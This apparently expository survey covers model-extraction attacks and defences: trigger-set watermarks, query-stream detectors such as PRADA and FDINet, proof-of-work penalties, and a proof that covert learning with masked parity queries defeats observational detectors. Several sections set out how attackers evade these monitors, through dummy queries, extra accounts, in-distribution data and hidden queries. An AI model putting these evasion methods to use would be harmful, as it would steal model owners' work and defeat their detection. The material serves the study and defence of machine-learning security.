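# Distinguisher Defences Against Model Extraction and Watermark Removal

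## What is being told apart, and what can an attacker know?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers to queries, without needing the model's files. Companies sell access to models through a prediction interface (an API). A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets back an output, such as the label "truck". A customer who keeps enough of these pairs can train a second model on them. This second model is called the surrogate, and Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, also found it under names such as substitute, knockoff, clone and student. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, an ordinary engineering practice that counts as extraction when the owner has not permitted it.

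Watermark removal is a related attack. An owner plants a recognisable pattern in a model, or in the text and images it produces, and the attacker tries to destroy the pattern while keeping the model or its output useful. In ownership verification, an owner tries to show that a suspect model came from their own.

### An owner, a thief and a judge

Suppose an owner has spent a year on a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, and charges a small fee per query. A thief sends in fifty thousand photographs, trains a surrogate on the answers and offers the same service at half the price. The owner suspects a copy, but the rival may be innocent. Two good classifiers agree on most photographs because both are mostly right, so agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of copying. The owner therefore goes to a judge, a third party trusted to run a test correctly and keep the evidence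 confidential. The roles of owner, thief and judge come from *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019), in which the judge needs no access to the suspect model beyond querying it.

The first attacks on commercial prediction services date from 2016, when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them through the query interface with no prior knowledge of the parameters. Extracting a handwritten-digit model from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The longest of their four attacks on these services, against a BigML decision tree, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

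The Amazon attack required little more than school algebra. A logistic regression with *d* input features has *d* weights and one offset, and its confidence value is a fixed function of their weighted sum. Inverting that function gives one linear equation per query, so *d* + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the whole model. The obvious countermeasure was to withhold the confidence values and return only labels. Extraction then took up to 100 times as many queries, but Tramèr and colleagues still extracted models that matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space.

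Those were small models. With a large neural network, the thief usually just trains on the answers, and the result is never an exact duplicate. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes how even running a defender's own training procedure twice produces two different networks, because of randomness in the initial weights, the order of the data and even the hardware. The paper distinguishes accuracy, meaning right answers, from fidelity, meaning the same answers as the original, mistakes included. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service wants accuracy, while an attacker on reconnaissance for a further attack on the original wants fidelity. Our thief wants accuracy, which makes the judge's work harder because a surrogate can differ from the original in many places and still be stolen. By 2025, researchers had applied the same query-and-imitate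 approach to language models, where it now also includes large distillation campaigns against commercial services (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*).

### Distinguishers and their errors

A distinguisher is any procedure that decides which of two sources an observation came from. Cryptographers have a standard way to score one. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, set up two experiments that differ only in the source, and take the difference between the rates at which the procedure gives a particular verdict. For a procedure *D* that examines a suspect model and returns "copy" or "independent", the advantage is

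$$\left|\Pr[D \text{ returns "copy"} \mid \text{copy}] - \Pr[D \text{ returns "copy"} \mid \text{independent model}]\right|$$

A coin flip has advantage 0 and a perfect test has advantage 1. A test that flags 95% of copies and 5% of independent models has advantage 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If *D* is this test and is given a copy or an independent model with equal probability, it guesses correctly 95% of the time. That is 0.45 better than a coin flip, or half the advantage.

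A false positive is a "copy" verdict on an independent model, and a false negative is a copy that the test misses. For any test better than chance, the advantage is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, so it doesn't show how the errors are split. A test with 5% of each error has the same advantage as a test with no false positives that misses one copy in ten. The first would be poor evidence in court, because it would lead to about fifty false accusations per thousand independent models.

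For this reason, researchers usually fix the false-positive rate first and then measure the detection rate. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, fix it at one in a million unmarked images. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026), a comparison of text watermarks, uses 5%. A detection rate measured at one of these settings is almost no guide to the rate at the other.

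Four such decisions come up in the contest between owners and attackers, and the owner does not make all of them.

| What arrives | The two possible sources | Who decides | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client's queries to the owner's service | An extraction attack, or ordinary use | The owner | The service blocks or degrades a paying customer |
| A suspect model | A copy, or an independently built model | The owner or a judge | A false accusation |
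| A query to the suspect model | The owner's verification query, or an ordinary one | The thief | The thief gives a real customer a useless answer |
| A text or an image | Marked output of the model, or anything else | Whoever holds the detector | Somebody's own work passes for the model's |

The thief appears in the third row because a verification query only works if the thief returns the model's real output. A thief who can tell these queries apart from other traffic can refuse to answer them or return false answers. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) used this kind of evasion against watermarks. The owner wants the test of the suspect model to have a high advantage and the thief's test of incoming queries to have an advantage near zero.

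### The trigger-set test

The owner in the story needs questions that an innocent model would get "wrong" and a copy would get "right". *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) supplied a scheme for this that later work still builds on.

1. The owner collects 100 abstract images that belong to none of the model's classes and gives each one a class at random. One of the published examples, a meaningless pattern, carries the label "automobile". These images and labels are the trigger set, and they serve as the key.
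2. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, with a date. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the contents, and the owner cannot swap them later.
3. The owner trains the model on its ordinary data with a few trigger images mixed into every batch. Two per batch worked best.
4. When a suspect model turns up, the owner privately gives the trigger set to the judge.
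5. The judge checks that it matches the commitment and that the labels really are wrong by ordinary standards, then sends the images to the suspect model and counts how many of the secret labels come back.

The scheme exploits what is otherwise a security flaw. A large network has far more parameters than its task requires, so it can memorise arbitrary exceptions. An attacker who plants such exceptions has built a backdoor, and Adi and colleagues use the same method to mark a model for its owner. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their marked models returned the secret label for all 100 triggers. Marking did not reduce ordinary accuracy, which was 93.8% for a model marked from the start and 93.4% for an unmarked one. Unmarked models returned the secret label for 7.0% of the triggers, and for 1.0% on a similar dataset with 100 classes, which is roughly what chance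 would give.

The judge now needs a threshold. Take a smaller set of 20 triggers and ten classes, and suppose an innocent model matches each trigger with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It will match two on average. The probability that it matches 12 or more is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{20-k}\approx 5.8\times10^{-8}$$

or about 6 times in 100 million. A judge who demands 12 matches will practically never convict an innocent model by bad luck.

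The same calculation gives the chance of missing a stolen copy. If the thief's handling of the model has damaged the mark so that each trigger works with probability 0.8, the copy still reaches 12 matches 99% of the time. If the thief lowers that probability to 0.5, the test catches only one copy in four. Lowering the bar to eight matches would catch 87% of those copies, but it would also wrongly flag an innocent model about 4 times in 10,000. So a thief only has to weaken the mark enough that the judge must choose between missing most stolen copies and flagging more innocent models.

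Szyller and colleagues use this calculation in general form, with a match probability of 1/*m* for *m* classes. More classes help the owner. With 256 classes and 70 triggers, the judge can accept an 80% error rate on the triggers and still keep the chance of a lucky pass below 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses the same binomial sum, with 2,000 queries, ten classes and a match threshold of only 20%.

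These tiny probabilities depend on the triggers being fixed beforehand. Otherwise, someone with two unrelated models could search for inputs on which they disagree, record the second model's answers and present the list as a "watermark" that the second model matches perfectly. The commitment and its date therefore matter as much as the arithmetic, so Szyller and colleagues have the owner register the model and the watermark publicly before any dispute.

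The scheme may also fail against the thief in our story, who extracts the model by sending it photographs. Copying the model's file would copy the trigger behaviour too, but this thief has no reason to send the abstract images, so the surrogate need not learn how the model responds to them. Szyller and colleagues made this point against the watermarks of the time, and moved the marking from the model's training into the answers the service returns.

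### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence works depends heavily on what its designers assume the attacker knows. Papers make different assumptions, but most fit on a single scale of attacker knowledge.

- The attacker knows nothing about the defence, and does only what would be natural anyway: retraining a model a little, compressing an image, rewording a text. *PURA* (2026), a text watermark, has an attacker of this sort, who edits without regard to how the mark works.
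- The attacker knows that some defence exists. This is already enough to start gathering evidence. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), one attacker on an audio watermark knows nothing of the algorithm, but collects marked clips and ordinary speech, trains a home-made detector to separate them, and then attacks that.
- The attacker knows the method but not the key. The stronger attacker in *PURA* has the full public specification and can run imitations of the watermark at home.
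- The attacker knows the method and also has detector access, which means being able to submit items to the defender's detector and see the verdicts.
- The attacker has the key. Few designs claim to survive this, but it is useful as a worst case. Gesny and Giboulot gave away the key of an older image watermark so as to compute the best possible attack on it.

An adaptive attacker knows the method and designs the attack around it, so the term covers the last three cases. Detector access itself varies a lot. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested a text watermark that uses a secret key to steer the random choice of each word. An attacker who replaced a tenth of the words without detector access removed the mark 1.5% of the time. A detector that answered only yes or no raised this to 1.6%. One that returned a score for every token (a word or piece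 of a word) raised it to 72.2%, which is unsurprising because such scores come close to revealing the key.

On this scale, security engineers assume by default that an attacker knows "the method but not the key". Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883, and the second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security should depend only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The assumption is reasonable for AI models because researchers publish most of these methods, so a serious defence should withstand at least this kind of attacker.

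The principle does not carry over perfectly to models. Petitcolas also takes from the old rules that secrets should be few and easy to replace, but a trigger set is hard to replace. Once a judge's test has exposed the triggers, anyone who has seen them can retrain a copy so that it no longer responds to them, and the owner cannot plant new ones in a copy the thief already holds. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and revealing one per dispute, or proving the match with a protocol that never reveals the triggers. Some newer defences have no key at all. Gesny and Giboulot make this criticism of image watermarks that rely on a trained neural network for detection, since publishing the detector leaves nothing secret.

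A defence layer is a mechanism an owner adds to a distinguisher to keep it working when an attacker tries to defeat it. It is meant to force the attacker to learn something they could otherwise ignore. For example, once the owner plants triggers, a thief with a stolen file, who previously had nothing to look for, must find out which 100 images, out of an effectively endless supply, will reveal the theft.

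How much this protects depends on what the attacker can learn from. The attacker in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* has marked texts, ordinary texts and the published design, but no key or detector. The attacker works out which words the key favours by counting which ones appear unusually often after a given context. In a control, the attacker pushes towards a random word list instead, and the gain over this control measures how much of the key has leaked. Some attacks work without a detector or any knowledge of the key. In tests by Milis and colleagues, having another language model paraphrase the whole text removed the same watermark 70.4% of the time.

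## Can a service tell an extraction attack from ordinary use?

A model's owner first has a chance to stop an extraction attack while the queries are arriving. The owner can see the inputs, the account that sends them and the model's answers, and must decide from these whether the client is an ordinary customer or is training a surrogate. Nearly all detectors rely on the assumption that an attacker's inputs differ measurably from a customer's. Some compare a client's queries with one another, and others compare them with the owner's training data.

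### The spacing between queries

In 2018, extraction attacks on neural networks relied largely on synthetic inputs. The attacker trained a rough surrogate on a few real images, worked out which small change to each image would most affect the surrogate's answer, and sent the altered copies to the owner's model. One such attack, by Papernot and colleagues, changed every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range. On a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, this puts each copy about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from its original, whatever the digit. The distances between customers' images are not this regular.

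*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks for extraction attacks by checking the distances between queries, separately for each client. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's queries to do much the same.

1. The model classifies the new query. PRADA measures its distance to the client's stored queries of the same predicted class and records the smallest. For images this is the ordinary straight-line distance between pixel values.
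2. If the smallest distance exceeds a cut-off for that class, PRADA stores the query for later comparisons. The cut-off is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the queries already in store, and it never falls. This keeps the memory needed to between 1 and 30 megabytes per client.
3. Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and runs the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality, on the rest.
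4. If the test statistic *W* falls below a threshold δ, PRADA raises the alarm. The owner sets δ beforehand, using traffic known to be harmless.

The statistic is

$$W=\frac{\bigl(a_1x_{(1)}+a_2x_{(2)}+\dots+a_nx_{(n)}\bigr)^2}{(x_1-\bar{x})^2+(x_2-\bar{x})^2+\dots+(x_n-\bar{x})^2}$$

where *x*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the mean and the constants *a<sub>i</sub>* come from what a sorted sample from a bell curve should look like. *W* is close to 1 for normal data. A pile of distances at 2.8 drags it down.

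PRADA detected all the extraction attacks published before it, with no false positives on simulated customers. It detected the Papernot attack on the digit classifier after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered copies of earlier ones. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, but the first 5,000 were random noise, from which an attacker learns little about a neural network.

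Juuti and colleagues also designed new attacks, one of which was harder to detect. It altered images in larger steps, which made the distances between its queries look natural on a traffic-sign classifier. PRADA missed it at δ = 0.87, the setting that gave no false positives. At δ = 0.94, PRADA caught it after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms on a simulated car, whose legitimate queries were oddly spaced because it photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer.

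An adaptive attacker who knows the method and δ can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. This is a lower bound, because they chose the distances without making images that would produce them, and their attempts to make suitable images from random noise failed. Spreading queries across more accounts is simpler, since PRADA never compares one client with another.

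To evade PRADA, an attacker has to know how far apart ordinary queries lie. An attacker with a large collection of real photographs doesn't need to work this out, because none of the photographs is an altered copy of another and so their spacing doesn't reveal the attack. In Knockoff Nets, an attack published in 2019, the attacker takes photographs from a public source, sends them to the model regardless of what it is for, and trains a surrogate on the answers, usually starting from a freely available network. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested PRADA against natural images in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*. When they set it to pass 95% of ordinary queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it also passed 95.5% of the attack queries, so it did no better than chance.

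### Photographs of the wrong kind

Knockoff Nets has a different weakness, because most of the photographs it sends have nothing to do with the model's task. A service that reads traffic signs would receive pictures of dogs and teapots. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) first confirmed that the attack works, using 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection in 1,000 categories. Their surrogates kept 75% to 97% of the original's accuracy on five tasks. They then trained a filter to separate the owner's training images from 90,000 other ImageNet photographs. The filter is a ready-made image network with a new final layer, which an owner can train in minutes.

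The filter caught 99% of attack queries and passed 99% of ordinary ones for both traffic signs and retina scans. Both rates were 96% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on bird species. On Caltech-256, a general collection of everyday objects, it caught only 63% of attack queries and passed only 56% of ordinary ones, an advantage of 0.19 compared with 0.98 for traffic signs. The filter did worse on Caltech-256 because 42% of that collection's labels also occur in ImageNet. Rates barely changed when the attack photographs came from a collection that wasn't used to train the filter.

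If a filter judges each query alone with 99% accuracy, and one query in a thousand is hostile, about 91% of the queries it flags will come from ordinary customers. But spreading the attack over many accounts doesn't help an attacker evade the filter, because it keeps no record of who sent each query.

To get past the filter, an attacker must know what the model is for and have unlabelled images from the same domain. Knockoff Nets assumed an attacker who did not even know the task, which is unrealistic when a service advertises what it does. Atli and colleagues point out that public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply images from almost any domain. Even the retina scans in their experiment came from a public Kaggle competition. They expect the filter to do no better than chance against an attacker with such images, and they consider this limit inherent in every method that looks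 for out-of-distribution queries, meaning inputs unlike the training data. They argued this without measuring it, and a later impossibility theorem addresses the question mathematically.

Collecting relevant images also helps the attacker make a more accurate copy. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the four other classifiers, the surrogates reached between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy. Relevant images are also harder to detect, so the attacker does not have to choose between accuracy and avoiding detection.

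### Batches and accounts

A single query gives little evidence of an attack, even with newer detectors. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to fill in hidden parts of the owner's images, on the theory that it would reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. The score combines the reconstruction error with the change in the predicted label. At a setting that caught 95% of Knockoff queries, the method wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary queries on handwritten digits but 44% on CIFAR-10, which is far too many for a service to block.

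A service can instead pool many queries before reaching a verdict. *PRADA* already did this, and *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) extended the idea to all three types of attack then in the literature, again by monitoring each user continuously. An attacker who knew about that detector had to either stop or pay for extra innocuous queries.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's internal representations of images instead of their pixels. It uses 20 to 100 typical training images per class as anchors. For each query, it measures how far the query's representation lies from those of the anchors in its predicted class, at five depths of the network. A small classifier judges each query from these distances, and the method combines the judgements in a batch of 50 or 500 queries by voting. With batches of 50, FDINet detected every batch from the Knockoff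 attack on traffic signs, with no false positives. On CIFAR-10 it detected 80%, with 4.1% false positives, because the attacker's photographs partly overlapped with CIFAR-10's own subjects. PRADA detected nothing in the same comparison, but the test was hardly fair because PRADA needs more than 100 distances before it can run.

Yao and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Their adaptive attacker has a public image network and a small batch of the owner's training images, and alters each query until the network's representation of it resembles those of the training images. This cut detection of Knockoff on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 51% with one public network and to 32% with another, but detection on traffic signs stayed above 99%. The attack is hard to mount because a careful owner keeps the training images private. Diluting each batch with harmless images is easier, but it required 2.5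 to 5.8 times as many queries in total, and the attacker also had to know the alarm threshold.

Mei and colleagues keep a sliding window of each account's latest queries, between 8 and 256 of them, and compare it with the training data class by class. For class *c*, the discrepancy is

$$d_c=\lVert\mu^{r}_c-\mu^{a}_c\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma^{r}_c+\Sigma^{a}_c-2\left(\Sigma^{r}_c\Sigma^{a}_c\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

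Here μ is the average internal representation and Σ its covariance, for the reference data (*r*) and the account (*a*). The first term grows when the account's images differ on average from the training images, and the rest grows when they vary differently. The account's score is the sum over classes, weighted by how many of its queries fall in each. On CIFAR-10, eight queries were enough to separate attackers from customers perfectly. When the customers' images came from a different source, the detector needed 16 queries and let 1% to 2% of the attack through while passing 95% of ordinary use.

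Pooling by account is vulnerable to a thief who opens more accounts, a weakness that Atli's filter avoided. FDINet tries to counter this by first picking out suspicious accounts, then testing statistically whether two of them send queries with the same pattern of distances. In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 worked together, this identified colluding accounts with more than 91% accuracy. But every client sent 50,000 queries. A thief who split 50,000 queries across 20 accounts would send only 2,500 from each, and each account would still have to look suspicious on its own before FDINet compared it with others.

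One could instead pool all the traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which deals with language models, examines windows of queries from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It models a window under attack as a mixture

$$(1-\rho)P_b+\rho P_a$$

where *P<sub>b</sub>* is the distribution of benign queries, *P<sub>a</sub>* that of attack queries and ρ the attacker's share. Splitting the attack over accounts no longer helps if the window covers all of them. The trouble is dilution: the mixture differs from ordinary traffic by only ρ(*P<sub>a</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*), so if one query in a hundred is hostile, the detector has to find a difference a hundredth of the full size.

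False positives are also hard to measure at this level, because each batch counts as one observation. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests PRADA and two other detectors on batches of 50 language model prompts. It sets the alarm thresholds on 16 benign batches and estimates the false positive rate on four more. With four batches, the estimate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is too coarse for an owner with thousands of customers. AI companies also look for extraction account by account, but they have far more traffic to calibrate on.

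### Charging computation instead of blocking

A false positive does less harm if the penalty is mild. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a service give every client the correct answer, but only after the client's computer solves a puzzle. The puzzle gets harder the more the client appears to be extracting the model.

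To measure this, the owner trains up to 250 "teacher" networks on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. The more they agree, the less the answer reveals about any particular part of the data, and the lower the query's privacy loss (a quantity from differential privacy, the mathematical study of such leaks). They tend to disagree on unfamiliar images, so those queries have a high privacy loss. The service adds up each user's losses and subtracts the total expected from an ordinary user making the same number of queries. The required puzzle time grows as *a<sup>x</sup>*, where *x* is the difference and *a* was 1.0075 in the experiments.

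The puzzle is to find a string of characters that, when added to the server's challenge, gives a hash (a scrambled digest) starting with *k* zero bits. This takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

Across four datasets and eight attacks, attack queries accumulated privacy cost up to 7 times faster than benign ones. The ratio was often smaller, but the exponential penalty magnifies small differences. On CIFAR-10, Knockoff's total privacy cost was only 18% above an ordinary user's, but its running time rose 160-fold.

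| Model and client | Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary user | Digits | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Digits, Knockoff | ImageNet | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| Digits, MixMatch | Digits | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary user | CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
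| CIFAR-10, Knockoff | CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The defence makes the Knockoff attacker wait about six hours instead of a minute or two, but six hours of computing is still little compared with the year the model took its owner. The defence hardly affects the MixMatch attacker. This attacker has unlabelled images of the right kind, sends some of them to the service for labels, and trains on those together with an equal number that it never sends. On digits, 100 queries were enough for 98.0% accuracy. The "ordinary user" rows also show a weakness in the defence, because a client who sends only ordinary digits can already train a 98.4% copy in 84 seconds.

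The easiest way to lower the cost is again to send the sort of images customers send. An attacker who has only a few can mix them with unrelated ones. In tests by Dziedzic and colleagues, mixing gave a lower cost and a better copy than unrelated images alone, but a worse result than ordinary images alone.

An attacker can also choose the lowest-cost queries from an unrelated collection, but the time this saves depends heavily on how well the attacker knows the costs. On photographs of house numbers, with a variant of the cost measure, 25,000 Knockoff queries took 247,506 seconds. An attacker who guessed the costs from a surrogate's uncertainty still needed 224,868 seconds. An attacker who knew each query's exact cost needed only 254 seconds, and the copy was 88.3% accurate, against 92.5% for plain Knockoff. On CIFAR-10, knowing the exact costs only halved the time. Exact costs should be hard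 to obtain, since they depend on the owner's private data.

Multiple accounts are a problem here too, because each one starts a new running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query, but left that to future work. SAME's per-query score could be used to set the difficulty, and Xie and colleagues tested it with puzzles of this kind.

### When the attacker's data look ordinary

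All of these defences are less effective when the thief has data resembling the customers'. How much this matters depends on whether such a thief is realistic, and Mei and colleagues say not. They call it a "fundamental assumption" that customers' queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do, and they argue that anyone with enough data from the original distribution has no need to steal a model.

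That argument overlooks the labels. An attacker may have plenty of photographs but lack the answers, which are what the service sells. The MixMatch results show how useful unlabelled photographs can be. Mei and colleagues' own test of adaptive attackers supports the same point. They gave an attacker 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to hide among unrelated ones, in a ratio of about one to ten. The detector still identified the attack, and the resulting copy reached only 25.9% accuracy. A copy trained on the answers to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images alone reached 70.8%, so the attacker would have done better to send only those images.

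Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, go further and call the assumption that attack queries are out of distribution "increasingly unreliable". Owners now train large models on vast, varied public data, so few inputs look unusual to those models, and attackers can collect similarly broad data for the same task. They also cite limited query budgets, presumably because an attacker who pays per query will not waste money on irrelevant images.

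Cheng and colleagues argue this from general trends and do not measure how often real attackers have such data. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, where Atli's filter was already failing in 2019, and weaker for a narrow service whose inputs are scarce. They propose that services stop sorting queries and serve everyone from a group of models trained to be hard to copy. Against one attack that generates its own queries, this cut the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 41% when the service returned full probabilities. Against a similar attack that needs only labels, accuracy fell from 85% to 71%.

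## Is there a proven limit to detecting extraction from queries?

Each detector described so far missed some attacker. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no detector of this type can provably stop extraction.

The theorem is about observational defences, such as PRADA, which classify each client by the distribution of its queries. A good observational defence should be complete, meaning that ordinary clients can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it detects extractors and stops them before they can reverse-engineer the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service can be sound by refusing everyone or complete by accepting everyone.

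### The argument that detection could work

Extraction is a form of learning in which the learner makes up inputs and asks for the answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) made this link explicit and used existing learning algorithms as attacks. Some functions, such as small decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the input), are much easier to learn this way than from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer (*Covert Learning*, 2021) noted that an efficient algorithm can learn these trees from chosen queries, but that nobody knew of one that could learn them from random examples.

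The owner can use this gap. Suppose the defence accepts only clients whose queries are no more useful than random examples. A thief who copied the model despite this defence would in effect have learned it from random examples, so if such learning is infeasible, the theft is too. The learning problem has to be hard for typical models of the class, because the owner's model isn't protected if only some other, contrived model is hard to learn. Karchmer uses this argument to show how a complete and sound defence would give provable security.

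The phrase "no more useful than random examples" is the weak point, because a detector has only the queries, while the thief can also keep private notes on how they were chosen. Queries that look random to the detector can still be useful to the thief, much as an encrypted message looks random but can be read with the key.

### The theorem and covert learning

Karchmer's theorem concerns models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, meaning one whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits. If the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption holds, no polynomial-time observational defence with a basic form of completeness can be sound for these models.

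The attack comes from covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced with the example of a biologist who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein, but whose experiments anyone can watch. She needs experiments that are informative to her and useless to the onlookers. Formally, a covert learner must come with a simulator, a program that receives only random examples of the function and produces a fake record of queries and answers. No efficient distinguisher may have more than a negligible advantage in telling the fake record from the real one.

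A defence against extraction is in the onlookers' position, and the theorem follows in three steps.

1. The defence is complete, so it serves a client who sends random inputs.
2. If it blocked the covert learner noticeably more often than that client, the defence itself would be an efficient distinguisher between the two.
3. The assumption rules out such a distinguisher, so the covert learner also gets its answers and copies the model.

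The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the owner uses. Karchmer describes the attack as black-box and nonadaptive, so the attacker can write every query in advance. The attack evades detection whether the owner measures the spacing of queries or trains a neural network to classify them. A secret key doesn't help the detector, because a detector with a key is still an efficient procedure. Pooling queries across accounts also fails, because the complete record looks random. But the attacker does have to know what kind of input the service treats as ordinary.

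### Learning Parity with Noise

A parity function returns 1 if certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A secret string *k* marks those positions. If *k* is 10110, they are the first, third and fourth.

Someone who can choose the inputs can learn *k* with one query per bit. For example, the answer to 00100 is the third bit of *k*. Random inputs work almost as well, because each answer is a linear equation in the bits of *k*, and about *n* of these equations determine an *n*-bit secret.

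Solving linear equations no longer works if the function returns the wrong bit with some fixed probability, because the method adds equations together and the errors accumulate until the result is useless. Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is the problem of recovering *k* from random inputs and noisy answers. In a second version, the task is only to tell the noisy answers from coin flips, and an efficient solution to either version yields one for the other. The LPN assumption is that no efficient solution exists. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) cite an experiment in which a standard method needed 3.12 days on 64 processor cores to recover a 26-bit secret. The noise rate was 49.8%, far higher than in the construction below, but the construction's secrets are also far longer.

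### Hiding a question

Canetti and Karchmer first build a covert learner for noisy parities. As a five-bit example of how it works, suppose the owner's model is the parity function with *k* = 10110, and ignore the noise in its answers for now. The thief wants the third bit of *k*, but sending 00100 would look odd, especially after 10000 and 01000.

1. The thief sends five random strings and records the answers.

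| String | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> = 11010 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> = 01101 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> = 10001 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>4</sub> = 00111 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>5</sub> = 01011 | 1 |

2. The thief secretly picks some of these strings, say *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The sum is 10111.
3. Adding the real question, 00100, gives 10011. The thief then flips a random bit, say the last, and sends 10010.
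4. The model returns 0.
5. The two picked strings had answers 0 and 1, so together they contributed 1 to this result. Adding that 1 back gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is the third bit of *k*.

In symbols, the masked query is

$$\hat q = Xs \oplus e \oplus q$$

where *q* is the real question, the columns of *X* are the random strings, *s* marks the secret selection, *e* marks the flipped bits and ⊕ is the bit-by-bit addition. If *y* is the list of answers to the random strings, the thief unmasks the reply by adding the entries of *y* that *s* selects.

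Without the flips, an owner who guessed *q* could find the selection by solving linear equations. The flips make *Xs* ⊕ *e* a set of noisy parities with *s* as the secret, and telling it from a random string is exactly the second version of LPN. Adding *q* to a string that looks random gives another string that looks random. With five bits, the owner could try all 32 selections, but with thousands of bits there are too many to try. The owner's knowledge of *k* doesn't help, because the thief chooses the mask without reference to *k*.

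The flips sometimes make the model's answer misleading. In the example, flipping the last bit was harmless because the model ignores that bit. If the thief had flipped the first bit instead, the query would have been 00011, the model would have returned 1, and the thief would have wrongly concluded that the third bit of *k* was 0.

With longer strings, such errors are common. When *n* = 10,000, for example, each bit of *k*, *s* and *e* in the construction is 1 with probability 1/√*n*, or 1 in 100, and the model gives a wrong answer equally often. A masked query combines about 100 earlier strings and has about 100 flipped bits. On average, one flip lands on a position that matters and one of the 100 recorded answers is wrong. Errors cancel in pairs, so the unmasked bit is still right about 50.9% of the time. Canetti and Karchmer prove a rate above 50.1% for large *n*. The thief repeats the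 procedure with fresh masks and takes a majority vote.

To recover all 10,000 bits with 99% confidence this way, the thief needs roughly 70,000 rounds, each with 10,000 random strings and 10,000 masked questions, or about 1.4 billion queries in total. A thief who didn't try to hide could ask about each bit seven times and finish in 70,000 queries.

### From parities to decision trees

Parities have little commercial value on their own, but any function of a string of bits can be written as a weighted sum of them. For a small decision tree, a few short parities have most of the weight. Canetti and Karchmer use masked queries to look for these parities, estimate their weights, and take the sign of the weighted sum as the prediction. The copy is a formula instead of a tree, but it should give nearly the same answers.

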